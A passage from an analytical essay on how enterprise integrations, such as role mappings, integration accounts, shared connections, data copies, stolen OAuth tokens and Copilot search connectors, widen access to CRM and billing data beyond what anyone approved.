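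Hunt and colleagues wrote SCIM mainly for links between two systems. They also advise companies to think about longer chains, in which the receiving service passes the information on to a third service. Their specific advice covers service agreements and the privacy of personal information, but they don't offer a way to trace the access that results at the end of the chain.

### One change, step by step

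Suppose Priya, a sales analyst, joins a project whose members need access to a shared mailbox and some planning documents. Everyone on the project belongs to a directory group called Revenue Analysts.

1. Priya's manager asks the group's owner to add her, and the owner does so.
2. The directory sends the billing application a PATCH request that adds Priya to its copy of the group. If she has no billing account yet, the directory first creates one with a POST request.
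3. The billing application checks the directory's credential and confirms that the directory may change groups.
4. A role mapping in the billing application gives every member of Revenue Analysts the role of Invoice Viewer. A billing administrator set this up two years ago, when the group had four members who all worked on invoices.
5. Priya opens the billing application and can read every customer's invoices.

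The group's owner decided that Priya belonged in the group, and the billing administrator decided long ago that the group should see invoices, but nobody decided that Priya herself should see them. The check in step 3 tests only whether the directory may send updates, so it would pass for any name on the list. Under GitLab's procedure for finance systems, her manager and the owner of the billing system would both have had to approve the Invoice Viewer role for her by name.

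Whether Priya's access to invoices is unapproved depends on what the group's owner could have known. If the group's description mentions billing, the owner effectively approved it. If the mapping appears only in the billing application's settings, the owner could not have learned of it from the directory, so the invoices belong to U. Unapproved access can also arise without a change to Priya's membership. Someone might nest another group inside Revenue Analysts, or a billing administrator might change the mapping from Invoice Viewer to a role that can issue credit notes.

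The next quarterly review should catch some of this, because Priya's role will be on the list for the billing application and the application's owner can object. But a list with the fields that GitLab recommends would not show that the role came from a group. If the owner deletes the role by hand but leaves the group unchanged, the next synchronisation may restore it.

Synchronisation can also change roles without anyone deciding to change them. A customer of Zendesk, which makes customer support software, reported such a case on the company's forum. *Microsoft Entra ID randomly downgrades Agent Roles* (Marius13, 2025) describes a firm whose directory updates Zendesk about every 40 minutes. Occasionally an update reduced someone's role to "Light Agent", even if that person had been an administrator. "Agent" here means a human support worker. The fault took access away instead of adding any.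 Another user suggested that the directory was sending an empty or default role after a change to the person's identifier, but nobody in the thread confirmed this.

A forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens, though another customer replied that they had seen it too. According to Marius13, Zendesk's logs recorded the account owner as the person who made each change, because the directory was using the owner's credential. An auditor reading the logs would see the owner listed as having changed a colleague's role, when no person had done so. Few people would report an error that raised their own role, so such an error might have lasted until the next review.

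### One application at a time

These practices rested on the belief that a company controls its access as a whole if it approves and reviews the entitlements in each application. ISACA's 2011 article, for example, presents identity and access management as a way to ensure that "individuals can access only the resources to which they are entitled", and describes COBIT as giving management assurance that the necessary controls exist.

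The belief can be written in terms of the sets A and E. Let Eᵢ be what an account can do through its own entitlements in application i, and let P be whatever else it can reach through connections between applications. Then:

E = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ ∪ P

Perfect reviews would ensure that every Eᵢ lies within A. If P is empty, E then lies within A and U is empty, as the belief requires. Otherwise, U can still contain anything in P that nobody approved, however careful the reviewers were.

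Treating P as small was fairly reasonable in 2002, when many large companies kept orders, invoices and the ledger in one integrated suite from a vendor such as SAP or Oracle. The IT Governance Institute's guidance treats such suites as the usual place for controls on transactions. A thorough review of one suite could cover most of the path from order to cash. By 2015 many companies were buying their CRM, billing and reporting tools as separate cloud services. They still reviewed these services one at a time, while integration accounts and nightly data copies added to P.

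## The 2010s: how integrations pass access from CRM to billing to finance reporting

The connections companies made between their cloud services in the 2010s mostly pass access in one of four ways. An administrator can map roles in one application to roles in another. The link between two applications can run under a powerful account that many people use indirectly. An employee can share an app that carries her stored credentials. Or a scheduled job can copy records into a reporting tool, where the original restrictions no longer apply. Vendors kept many of these designs into the 2020s, and their documentation describes each one, including some faults they fixed only recently.

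### Role mapping between applications

Zoho sells a CRM and an accounting package called Zoho Books, and it lets salespeople handle invoices from inside the CRM. The setup instructions from Zoho come down to five steps:

1. An administrator links the CRM to the company's account in Zoho Books.
2. She picks the finance documents that will appear in the CRM: estimates, sales orders, purchase orders and invoices.
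3. She decides which customer, supplier and product records the two systems will keep in step. She can also have the CRM create an invoice whenever somebody wins a deal.
4. She opens each CRM profile, such as "Sales" or "Support", and ticks what its holders may do with each kind of document: view it, create and edit it, or email it to a customer.
5. She adds CRM users who have no Books account as "integration users", which requires no new Books licences.

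Access widens in the last two steps. A permission on a profile applies to everyone with that profile, as Zoho points out. If 30 people share the Sales profile and four of them chase late payments, ticking "View" for invoices lets all 30 see them.

Step 5 widens access because "integration user" is a ready-made role. The administrator has to find a role that includes every permission a job needs, and the role's other permissions come with it. Suppose a salesperson writes estimates and sometimes checks whether a customer has paid. She needs four permissions: to create, view and edit estimates, and to view invoices. The integration user role lets her create, view and edit all four kinds of document. That is 12 permissions, eight more than she needs. The administrator can remove some of them through the CRM profile, but only for everyone who has that profile.

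Zoho also expanded the role after companies had started to assign it. According to Zoho's *Enhancements to finance suite integrations*, the first version had six permissions, which let holders create, view and edit estimates but only view sales orders, purchase orders and invoices. After feedback from customers, Zoho extended full rights to all these documents and said it would email the people who already had the role. If an administrator had added 20 salespeople so that they could write estimates, they could now also issue invoices, unless their profile prevented it. The documentation she had relied on listed invoices as view-only, so the new rights belonged to U, the unapproved reach, at least until she heard about the change and let it stand.

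The mismatch can be larger when two applications protect data in different ways. Microsoft's CRM applications keep their records in a database called Dataverse, where access to a record depends partly on who owns it. In the company's finance applications, according to Microsoft's *Security model*, anyone who has access to a form also has access to the table behind it. A salesperson who can open only her own 40 customers in the CRM may need a finance role that gives her access to the table of all customers, because the role can't be limited to her 40.

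Software for managing access doesn't necessarily help with this. SailPoint, which sells identity governance software, has a connector that can assign people whole security roles in Microsoft's finance applications, but it doesn't cover the granular permissions inside those roles. Dual-write, Microsoft's own link between the CRM and finance sides, also needs some broad grants. Microsoft tells administrators to give the default team of the top business unit permission to read every Dataverse table in the link.

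The setting itself is usually the only record that a role mapping was approved. An auditor can see that the Sales profile may view invoices, but not whether anyone decided that a particular salesperson should. Removing access works fairly well in Zoho's design. Integration users can't open Books directly, so moving a salesperson to a profile without finance permissions ends her access to invoices. The risk of lingering access is greater when a mapping writes a role into the receiving application, because the role can remain if someone disconnects the link before the removal goes through.

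An administrator can make a separate profile for the four people who chase payments and reread the role's description whenever the vendor announces an improvement, but narrow roles can be hard to keep. *Zoho CRM -> Books Integration*, a customer's forum post, describes salespeople who suddenly couldn't create estimates from the CRM. They had the company's own "Sales Staff" role, while newer colleagues with Zoho's "Integration User" role could still create them. The customer had been contacting support for four or five days without getting an explanation. One post can't establish the cause, but a manager in that position has a reason to prefer Zoho's role.

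### The integration account

Before Zoho introduced integration users, its link ran entirely on the permissions of the administrator who had set it up. Only somebody who is an active admin in all of the company's active Zoho finance applications can set up the link, as Zoho's *Why is the following error message being displayed* explains, so it started out with very broad rights. A request then worked like this:

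1. A salesperson with no permission to use Books opened a customer's record in the CRM and filled in an invoice.
2. The CRM sent the invoice to Books under the administrator's credentials.
3. Books checked the administrator's permissions and accepted the invoice.
4. Books recorded the administrator as the person who had created it.

Access widens at step 2, where the salesperson's request takes on the administrator's authority. The link is a confused deputy, much like the compiler at Tymshare. Zoho has acknowledged that people without authorisation for Books could create transactions this way, and that Books sometimes produced inaccurate audit reports because it had recorded the wrong names. The CRM also did not handle Books' approval process properly. An invoice that needed a second person's approval in Books might therefore not have received it when it came from the CRM, which would defeat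 segregation of duties.

The fault is easy to write in terms of sets. Let T be the billing actions that the CRM lets the salesperson request, S the actions that the integration account may carry out, and B the actions that her own billing permissions allow. Under the old design she could carry out everything in T ∩ S. Her own permissions made no difference, so the excess was:

(T ∩ S) − B

If the integration account could do everything, its permissions did not limit the salesperson, who could do whatever the CRM's screens offered. Removing her Books account would not have changed what she could do. To stop her, the company had to remove the finance screens from her CRM profile. The only approval on record was the administrator's decision to set up the link, perhaps years before she joined.

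Zoho's new design runs actions under each person's own access, which changes T ∩ S to T ∩ B. Zoho planned to start moving existing customers to it around 29 October 2025. This is an improvement because Books can now reject a request from a person who lacks the permission, and can record the name of the person who made the request when it accepts one.

However, the move could turn unapproved access into a formal role without anyone approving it. Companies had three months to assign the new role themselves, after which Zoho would add people automatically based on their past use of the finance module. Some of them may have used it only because the old link never checked their permissions. Administrators could avoid formalizing that access by reviewing the list before the deadline.

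Microsoft uses a dedicated account for the link between its CRM and Business Central, an accounting and operations suite. The company says the account must be able to read, write, modify and delete data in the kinds of record that the link synchronises, and that only someone with the System Administrator role or equivalent privileges can set it up. Microsoft advises that no one else should hold the integration role. This stops people from using the account's permissions directly, but a salesperson who edits a customer's record in the CRM may still change the accounting system's copy if the link carries the edit.

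### Why companies give integration accounts broad access

The administrators who run these accounts have good reasons for what they do, starting with reliability. A synchronisation can stop if it lacks a single permission. Microsoft describes one dual-write failure that happened because the user behind it had no role with a particular privilege, and another that can occur after someone renames a team. The link between the accounting product Sage Intacct and the Salesforce CRM now lists synchronisation errors on individual customer and deal records. Sage presents this as a way to streamline troubleshooting, and it probably wouldn't have built the lists if errors were rare.

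The billing manager asks for full access for the integration account because nobody complains to her when it has too much. If an account with narrow access fails to deliver an order at the end of the month, somebody will call her about it that day. Each new field the sales team adds can also break a narrow account but not a broad one.

Reliability is another good reason to give the link its own account. In *Daily refresh fail*, a user called vibhoray describes a Power BI dataset that stopped updating when its owner left the organisation. A colleague could take over the dataset and enter new credentials, but the same problem would return when that colleague left. An account that belongs to no employee avoids this, but then nobody is obviously responsible for what the account can access.

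Cost can also favour using an integration account over individual ones. Business Central's integration account needs no licence, according to Microsoft, whereas a company may have to pay for each salesperson's account in the billing system. Without those accounts, the billing system can't tell the salespeople apart and can check only the integration account's permissions. This depends more on the vendor's prices than on any technical need. With its integration users, Zoho can identify each person in the accounting system without charging for another full licence.

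Administrators also have to work with the permissions that vendors offer and can't grant only part of one, as users of Xero's old scopes found. STAEDEAN's *Connect to Microsoft Dataverse* shows that an administrator setting up the Business Central link consents to full access to the Business Central data that the link will synchronise. For dual-write, Microsoft says that anyone who configures the mappings should be a System Administrator in both systems.

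Even if a customer reduces an account's permissions, the change may not last. Business Central has a "Redeploy Integration Solution" option that resets the account's permissions if somebody has changed them by hand. The option is useful for repairing a broken connection, but a colleague who uses it to fix an unrelated fault can also restore all the permissions an administrator removed.

These arguments justify different amounts of access. Reliability justifies granting every permission the link uses, and spending some staff time to add more when a new field breaks it, but not granting permissions the link never uses. When an error message names the missing privilege, it is practical to start with narrow access and add permissions in a test environment. Coarse scopes are a better reason for granting excess access, since only the vendor can fix them. An experienced administrator in Salesforce's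 guide found that most integrations worked without the full access their vendors had requested, which suggests that many companies could reduce access with little effort.

### The shared stored connection

Power Apps is a Microsoft tool that lets employees build simple business apps. An app that uses a company database needs credentials for it. Microsoft distinguishes an explicit connection, where each person who uses the app signs in to the database as herself, from an implicit one, where everyone uses the credentials of the person who made the app. Until January 2024, an implicit connection to SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, could go wrong in the following way:

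1. Maria in billing builds an app on the invoice database. She connects it with a username and password that can read and change every invoice.
2. She adds a filter so that the app shows only unpaid invoices from the western region.
3. She shares the app with 25 salespeople. Power Apps gives them the connection along with the app.
4. Tom, one of the salespeople, makes a new app and attaches it to Maria's connection.
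5. SQL Server receives a username and password that it recognises and returns every invoice. If Tom's app asks to change one, SQL Server allows that too.

Access widens at step 3, though no one may notice until somebody builds a second app. Maria probably thought she was sharing one screen of western invoices. Her filter applies only inside her app, not to the database, so it doesn't limit what an app built by Tom can show. The same is true of any read-only setting in her app, which doesn't restrict Tom's.

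Microsoft discouraged these connections unless the data was already public, and warned that users could discover even the name of the database, but people still used them. *Power Apps and secure implicit connections* (2023), a practitioner's post, reports that many of the apps its author saw every day relied on implicit connections. That is one person's impression, but the appeal is clear, because an explicit connection requires someone to give each of the 25 salespeople access to the database, while an implicit one works as soon as Maria shares the app.

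That extra work also creates a record of approval. With explicit connections, the database administrator has to decide whether each of 25 people should have access. If the connection is implicit, the administrator has decided only that Maria could have a login, and the database lists only that login. Power Apps lists the salespeople as people who may use an app.

Since January 2024, new apps have used what Microsoft calls secure implicit connections. The app sends its requests through a proxy, an intermediary that accepts requests only from that app. The proxy allows only the tables and the kinds of action, such as reading or updating, that the app had when Maria published it. The salespeople no longer receive the connection itself, so Tom cannot attach an app of his own.

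To secure older apps, companies must convert each one and also unshare the connections that people already received, according to Microsoft's *General availability of Secure Implicit Connections*. If a company converts Maria's app but doesn't unshare the connection, Tom can still use it to reach every invoice. Disabling Maria's account in the company directory may not cut off Tom's access, because SQL Server stores this kind of username and password separately. Changing the password would, but it would also break the app for everyone else until someone updated it.

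An administrator can use Microsoft's administration toolkit to list the apps with implicitly shared connections, then convert the apps and revoke the old connections. The login behind an app should be able to do only what the app does, so a screen for viewing invoices needs a login that can only read invoices. But even a secure implicit connection uses Maria's credentials, so SQL Server still can't distinguish one salesperson from another. If each salesperson should see different invoices, Microsoft recommends having them sign in as themselves and filtering the invoices in the database.

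### The data copy

Finance reports often use a copy of CRM and billing records, which a scheduled job writes to a separate dataset. This copying passes no permissions between the systems, so a list of role mappings would miss it. Access still spreads, because the dataset has its own access rules.

Salesforce's *Analytics Security Implementation Guide* (2022) describes how this works in CRM Analytics, the reporting product that Salesforce sells for its CRM:

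1. A job called a dataflow reads records from the CRM under a built-in account, the Integration User, which has "View All Data" access.
2. The job writes the records to a dataset.
3. Somebody shares the dataset with colleagues, often by sharing the folder that contains it.
4. Anyone who can open the dataset can read all its records, unless someone has added a row limit.

Access widens at step 3, when people who may see only some of the records in the CRM receive a dataset that holds all of them. A row limit on a dataset is a filter that Salesforce calls a security predicate. In one of the guide's examples, a dataset contains six sales targets for four account owners. Without a predicate, an owner called Keith sees all six. Someone then adds this predicate:

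'AccountOwner' == "$User.Name"

It returns only the rows where the owner's name matches the name of the person asking, so Keith now sees only his own target. Because the predicate compares full names, two colleagues named Maria Garcia would see each other's targets. Other examples in the guide avoid this problem by comparing user identifiers.

The general case needs three sets. Let C be the rows that the job copied, R(u) the rows that user u may read in the CRM, and F(u) the rows that the dataset's filter lets through for that user. The rows that she gains from the copy are:

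(C ∩ F(u)) − R(u)

With no filter, F(u) contains everything, and user u gains C − R(u). If Keith may see only his own target in the CRM, he gains the other five of the six rows. A good filter gives users no extra access, and it has to keep doing so as people change jobs and customers are reassigned.

According to an earlier edition of the guide, from when the product was called Wave Analytics, the product did not synchronise with the CRM's sharing rules. Salesforce told administrators to configure security separately. By 2022 the product had a feature called sharing inheritance, which applies the CRM's sharing rules to the rows of a dataset. It is on by default for new Salesforce customers, but someone still has to choose which objects each dataset inherits from.

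Sharing inheritance suits people who can see a modest number of records, but not those who can see a great many, such as a chief executive or a dashboard builder. For them, Salesforce requires a backup predicate. An administrator can set it to "false", which shows nothing to anyone whom sharing inheritance doesn't cover. This is safe but leaves the chief executive with an empty dashboard, so someone will soon ask for a more permissive predicate. Inheritance also slows down the copying jobs and the queries, especially when the sharing rules are complicated.

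The CRM's limits on which fields each user can see don't carry over to CRM Analytics. Salesforce's training page *Control Access and Secure Your Data* notes that administrators do not configure field-level security there. The job that copies data into a dataset can include a field only if the Integration User can read it. Suppose the CRM hides customers' credit limits from sales representatives. If the Integration User can read credit limits and the job copies them, a representative who opens the dataset can see them for every row she has access to. If the Integration User can't read them, the job fails, and the training page says to give the Integration User read access. An administrator can keep the field hidden by removing it from the job instead.

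Two details make mistakes likely even among people who know about the problem. A dataflow can set the predicate when it first creates a dataset, but changing the predicate in the dataflow later has no effect. An administrator who tightens the filter there may think she has fixed the problem, but she needed to edit the dataset itself. A filter can also rely on old information. In the guide's example of a filter based on the role hierarchy, the job stores each deal with a list of the roles above its owner. If the owner moves to another manager, the old manager can still see the deal in the dataset until the job runs again.

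Some datasets deliberately have no row filter. In the beta release of *Workforce Insights*, a personnel reporting product that Sage built on CRM Analytics, the dashboards for top executives had no row filters (called predicates), and only a permission set controlled who could open them. This is reasonable if only executives ever receive the permission set, but giving it to the wrong person would reveal everything in the dashboards.

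### Imported data in Power BI

Power BI can also copy data, in principle from any CRM or billing system. Microsoft explains that Import mode stores the data in the Power BI service, while DirectQuery mode leaves it at the source and sends a query when someone opens a report. For imported data, Microsoft states that Power BI doesn't use the source's security roles and that customers should define row-level security again in Power BI.

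Imports run on stored credentials. *Power BI Security* (2020) explains that Power BI connects as the author while she builds a report on her own computer, and with the credentials set for scheduled refresh once she has published it. The refresh credentials may belong to someone else. *Power BI Security Overview* noted this in 2014 and warned that the returned data could be a security concern. Suppose an author who may see only western invoices builds a report, checks it and shares it with the western sales team. That night the scheduled refresh runs under an account that can read all regions, and in the morning the team has invoices from every region, although nobody changed a permission.

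Once a dataset owner has entered credentials for a source, Power BI automatically applies them to her other datasets that use exactly the same connection and database. According to Microsoft, the screen looks as though she enters them each time. An account with broad access that she set up for one confidential report may therefore also supply the data for a report she intends to share widely.

In *User level data security*, a Power BI user called vickyd quotes Microsoft's statement that people who receive a finished report "are not authenticated against the original data source", and asks whether sales representatives would see a whole report on Salesforce data or only the records they can see in Salesforce. The representatives would see the whole report if the data were imported and Power BI had no row filter.

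DirectQuery avoids most of this if the customer also turns on single sign-on, which makes Power BI send the reader's own credentials to the source. The source can then apply its own row limits, and a change there takes effect in the report. For one type of report on Dataverse data, *Power BI Paginated Reports and data security* recommends ticking a checkbox that makes Power BI load the data with the reader's credentials. But readers then need accounts at the source, which brings back the cost of licences, and every report they open adds to the load on the billing system. Many companies will still prefer a copy for month-end reports.

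People can keep access to copied data after they lose access to the system it came from. If a salesperson moves to marketing and loses her CRM account but keeps her reporting account, she can still read customers' records in any dataset shared with her, including new records that arrive with each refresh. Removing the refresh account's access to the CRM would stop new records from arriving, but the rows from the last refresh would remain. Anyone who can open a Power BI file on a shared drive can also read the data imported into it.

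When data is copied into a reporting tool, someone at the source approves the extraction account, and someone in the reporting tool decides to share the dataset. Neither decision covers whether a particular reader should see a particular customer's invoices. *Power BI Security* recommends sharing an imported report only with people who may see the same data at the source, unless the report's author has defined row filters. That is good advice, but the author has to know who may see which data in a system she may not manage.

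An administrator has the most control during extraction, because nobody can read a field or row that the job never copied. In CRM Analytics, she can copy the Integration User's profile, remove the objects and fields that no report needs, and assign the reduced profile to the account. For Power BI, Microsoft suggests service accounts with read-only access to just the data they need, and new passwords about every three months. She then has to rebuild the row limits in the dataset and test them by signing in as an ordinary reader, because she sees everything under her own account and may not notice a missing filter.

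### The four mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Where access widens | Approval on record | If someone removes the original grant | What a careful administrator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role mapping | The receiving role covers more than the job needs, or the mapping covers more people than need it | The mapping itself, usually with no decision about each person | Access ends if the receiving system checks the mapping each time, but a role that the link has already written there may remain | Use separate profiles for people who need finance access, and recheck roles when the vendor changes them |
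| Integration account | The request of anyone who can trigger the link takes on the account's permissions | One consent when the administrator sets up the link | Removing a person's billing account changes nothing if the link uses only its own permissions | Use one narrow account for each link, and have the receiving system check the person who made the request |
| Shared stored connection | People who receive the app also receive the author's access to the data | The author's login, and a list of the people who may use the app | Converting the app leaves old connections working until someone revokes them | Convert old apps, revoke their connections, and let the database do the filtering |
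| Data copy | A privileged account extracts the records, and readers receive them without the source's limits | One approval for the extraction account and another for sharing the dataset | Readers keep the copied rows even after they lose their accounts at the source | Copy fewer fields and rows, rebuild the row limits and test them as an ordinary reader, or query the source with the reader's own credentials |

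## 2022 to 2025: stolen tokens and search assistants show how far access reached

A company can run an integration for years without learning how much it can read, because people have little reason to check one that works. Many companies found out when thieves stole the OAuth tokens behind popular integrations and copied whatever the tokens could open. The companies then had to work out what data that included and tell their customers. Companies also found out when employees began to use search assistants that cover many business systems at once, which could turn up records that nobody had meant those employees to see.

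An early theft came to light in April 2022 at GitHub, where companies store program code. The thief used tokens that GitHub's users had issued to two outside services, Heroku and Travis CI, to download data from dozens of organisations, according to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022). Three years later, a similar theft exposed companies' customer records.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. It also connects to a company's other systems to track its dealings with customers, so it held OAuth tokens for many companies' Salesforce CRMs. Salesloft, a sales software firm, bought Drift in 2024. The Record reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and spent months exploring the Salesloft and Drift systems.

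From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, the thief used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' CRMs. Google's security researchers described the thefts in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thief queried customer accounts, sales opportunities, user records and support cases, then searched the results for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which the researchers think were the main aim. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

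Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. When Google published its report on 26 August, Salesloft still believed that the thefts had affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August. The thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The thief could reach only accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift.

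Google now advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. To follow this advice, a company needed a list of everything it had ever connected to the chatbot, which Larsen and colleagues directed customers to find on Drift's settings page. Salesforce went further than revoking tokens and disabled all its integrations with Salesloft's products, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025).

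### What the chatbot could read

The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) published one of the fullest accounts. It had connected Drift to Salesforce so that visitors to its website could get in touch. It also handled customer support in Salesforce, and the thief copied the text of its support cases and the customers' contact details. Cloudflare didn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some had pasted them into their messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 API tokens, which are credentials that let a program use a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

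An access path therefore ran from a website chatbot through the CRM to the accounts of Cloudflare's customers. The last step relied on a credential in a free-text field rather than a role or permission, so a list of the chatbot's entitlements would not have included it.

At Avalara, which makes tax software, the thief could use the chatbot's access to search business contacts, support cases, sales operations data and billing line items, according to Avalara's *Security update regarding Salesloft Drift* (2025). Avalara found no evidence that payment data had leaked, but it couldn't establish exactly which records the thief had seen. Salesforce had told Avalara that it could not recreate the search results from its logs.

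The same chatbot could expose very different amounts of data, depending on what each company kept in its CRM and how it had divided that data. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a public list of their disclosures, includes three other makers of business and finance software, Workday, Workiva and Esker. All three lost data from their own CRMs, but not the data that customers keep in their products. Dynatrace lost only business contact details, because it doesn't handle support cases in Salesforce. HackerOne, which runs a service for reporting security flaws, credited its strict separation of data for keeping customers' reports out of reach.

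Few of these companies seem to have noticed the thefts themselves. The thief copied Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. The vendors cut Drift's connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until 23 August. Its customers heard about the theft on 2 September. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice. It investigated after the news broke and found one exposed email account.

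SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* reports that a Drift token could still open SpyCloud's CRM after the company had stopped using Drift. The token worked until SpyCloud learned of the token theft and ended the access. When an employee leaves, the personnel records usually trigger the removal of her accounts, but a company that stops using a chatbot may have no similar process for revoking its token.

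### Tokens that outlived their purpose

Gainsight makes software that connects to companies' CRMs to help them manage existing customers. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's computers, and it revoked every active token for the integration. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances (individual customers' systems).

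In *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, Gainsight's technology chief, Prem Parameswaran, reports that a person or group claiming to be the thieves sent investigators a file of 285 tokens, dating from October 2017 to August 2023. The thieves had tested about 250 of them on 22 October 2025 and, between 16 and 19 November, used the ones that still worked. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, gives a longer period of unauthorised access, starting on 23 October.

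Nobody found out where the tokens had leaked. Gainsight kept logs for one year, and the leak was at least two years old. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* linked the theft to Drift, but the age of the tokens makes this doubtful. According to Gainsight, its systems last held the full set around August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts.

Parameswaran blamed the long life of the tokens, which stayed valid until a customer replaced or revoked them. This was common in the industry because integrations can break when tokens expire. A connection that somebody approved in 2017 could still give access to a company's CRM eight years later, even if that person had since left. Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours. Parameswaran says the industry has moved from trying to keep tokens safe to assuming they will leak and limiting the damage.

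Salesforce described the Gainsight apps as "installed and managed directly by customers" in an advisory reproduced in *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign involving an application* (Dissent, 2025). Customers did approve the connections, but it seems unlikely that many were managing a token they had issued years earlier, since the integration worked and nothing prompted them to look at it.

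A comparable theft followed in June 2026 at Klue, whose software gathers information about its customers' competitors. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, the thieves took tokens that connected Klue to Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and several other products. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected, including the security firm Huntress, which lost price quotes and business contacts from its CRM. Huntress believes the thieves got into Klue with a credential that Klue had created to try out an integration. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue abandoned the integration but left the credential active.

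FINRA attributes the Klue theft to a group called Icarus, while SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes it to the better-known ShinyHunters. In response to the series of thefts, Microsoft extended one of its security products to analyse the permissions of connected apps and give each app a risk score.

These cases are strong evidence that integrations held broad access for years while few people watched them, but weaker evidence of U, the reach that nobody approved. Cloudflare described in detail what the thief took, but not what its administrators had agreed to when they connected the Drift chatbot. If they knew it could read every support case, the access was excessive but approved. The figures of 700 and 200 also count organisations that might have lost data, not confirmed losses.

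All these cases also depended on theft, whereas an analyst who can read invoices that nobody meant her to see hasn't stolen anything. The thefts still gave an unusually good measurement of E, the effective access of real integration accounts. Stealing a token doesn't change E, so the chatbot could presumably read those support cases and billing lines all along.

### How a search assistant builds its index

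A workplace search assistant can reveal unexpected access without any theft. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers employees' questions using the files and email they can open. Administrators can extend it to other systems through connectors, which copy content from those systems into a searchable index. Microsoft's *Salesforce CRM Copilot connector* covers the version for Salesforce, which works roughly as follows:

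1. An administrator signs in to Salesforce and authorises the connector, which receives an OAuth token.
2. The connector reads the company's accounts, contacts, leads, opportunities and support cases, and copies them into the index. A lead is a possible customer whom the sales team hasn't yet qualified.
3. With each record, it copies an access list of the people and groups who may see that record in Salesforce.
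4. It matches the Salesforce users on the list to people in the company's Microsoft directory.
5. When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the index and returns only records whose access list includes her.

Salesforce isn't involved in the last step, so Copilot's answer depends on whether the copied list is right. Let P(r) be the people who may read record r in Salesforce at this moment, and L(r) the people on the index's list for it. The copy can then go wrong in two directions:

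- L(r) − P(r) contains people who can read the record through Copilot but not in Salesforce.
- P(r) − L(r) contains people who may read it in Salesforce but can't find it through Copilot.

As usual, people are more likely to report missing access than extra access.

The connector's access resembles that of the integrations involved in the thefts. Microsoft tells administrators to give it the "Access and manage your data" scope, although it only needs to read data to build an index. Microsoft also tells them to keep the refresh token valid until somebody revokes it, so that the connection doesn't fail. Gainsight's tokens from 2017 could last for years under the same arrangement.

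### Where the copied permissions go wrong

Matching identities is simple if employees already sign in to Salesforce through their Microsoft directory account. Otherwise, an administrator has to set a rule for matching the two accounts. Anyone without a match is usually left off the list. For example, a connector for Therefore, a document management system, leaves out any user who isn't in the company's directory, according to Therefore's *Copilot Connector Permissions*.

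A wrong match is more serious. Suppose a rule matches people by email address. A sales director called Anna Smith leaves, but her Salesforce account stays open. The company then hires another Anna Smith as an assistant and gives her the director's old address. The index treats the assistant as the director, and Copilot will show her whatever the director could see.

Lists also go out of date. By default, the Salesforce connector checks for changed records every 15 minutes and rereads everything in a full crawl once a day. Only the full crawl updates the index with changes to the groups that control access. If a salesperson leaves the key accounts group an hour after a full crawl finishes, she can still find those customers' records for most of a day. The 15-minute checks keep the records current, so she may be able to read a note that a group member added after she left.

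A day's delay is tolerable for most sales records, though less so if she has just left for a competitor's account team within the same agency. Rules that depend on the date are harder for an index to follow. Each document's access list is worked out when the document is uploaded, and conditions that refer to the current date or time aren't supported. A rule that opens a contract to staff for 30 days after signing would need a list that changes by itself on the 31st day.

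Some of Salesforce's rules don't carry over to the index, even in a fresh copy. The table lists the gaps that Microsoft documents for its main Salesforce connector, with their likely effects.

| Rule in Salesforce | What the connector does | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by sales territory, through custom code or with personal groups | Does not support it | Hides records from people who may see them |
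| Field visibility through managed permission sets or permission set groups | Does not honour it | Leaves some fields out of the index or the results |
| A company-wide default that makes leads private | Does not honour it, because of a fault in the Salesforce interface it uses | Can show leads to people who may not see them in Salesforce |
| Field-level restrictions | Leaves restricted fields out unless an administrator includes them | Hides the fields by default, but shows an included field to everyone who can see the record |

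Most of these gaps make the index too strict. Sharing rules in Salesforce only add access, so a connector that doesn't apply one shows people less than they are allowed to see. People see too much when the connector doesn't apply a restriction, such as the private default for leads or a hidden field. If a Copilot administrator includes customers' hidden credit limits in the index, every sales representative who can see a customer's record can also see the limit, as in the reporting copies.

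Microsoft's connector for Salesforce Knowledge, a library of help articles, carries over fewer permissions. According to Microsoft, the connector checks only whether someone has access to the library, and supports neither sharing rules nor limits on particular fields or categories of article. If only the finance team may read an article on refund policy exceptions, its contents could therefore still appear in answers to anyone who can open the library.

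An administrator can also skip access lists by making the indexed records visible to "Everyone". By default, the main Salesforce connector shows records only to people who have access to them in Salesforce. But Microsoft warns that choosing "Everyone" by accident can expose sensitive content, and it explains how to check the setting afterwards. Like a missing row filter, the mistake is easy to overlook from an administrator's own account.

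Some customers want the assistant to enforce all of Salesforce's rules for each user. In September 2025, Jacaruso_CEO (2025) complained on Microsoft's forum that the built-in connectors did not honour profiles, field-level security and sharing rules, and called an integration account with access to everything "a compliance risk". According to Microsoft's current documentation, the main connector copies access lists and leaves out restricted fields by default, so the complaint seems partly too harsh. The complaint is right that the copy is incomplete, and the connector covers only five standard kinds of record and no custom objects.

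### The dispute over oversharing

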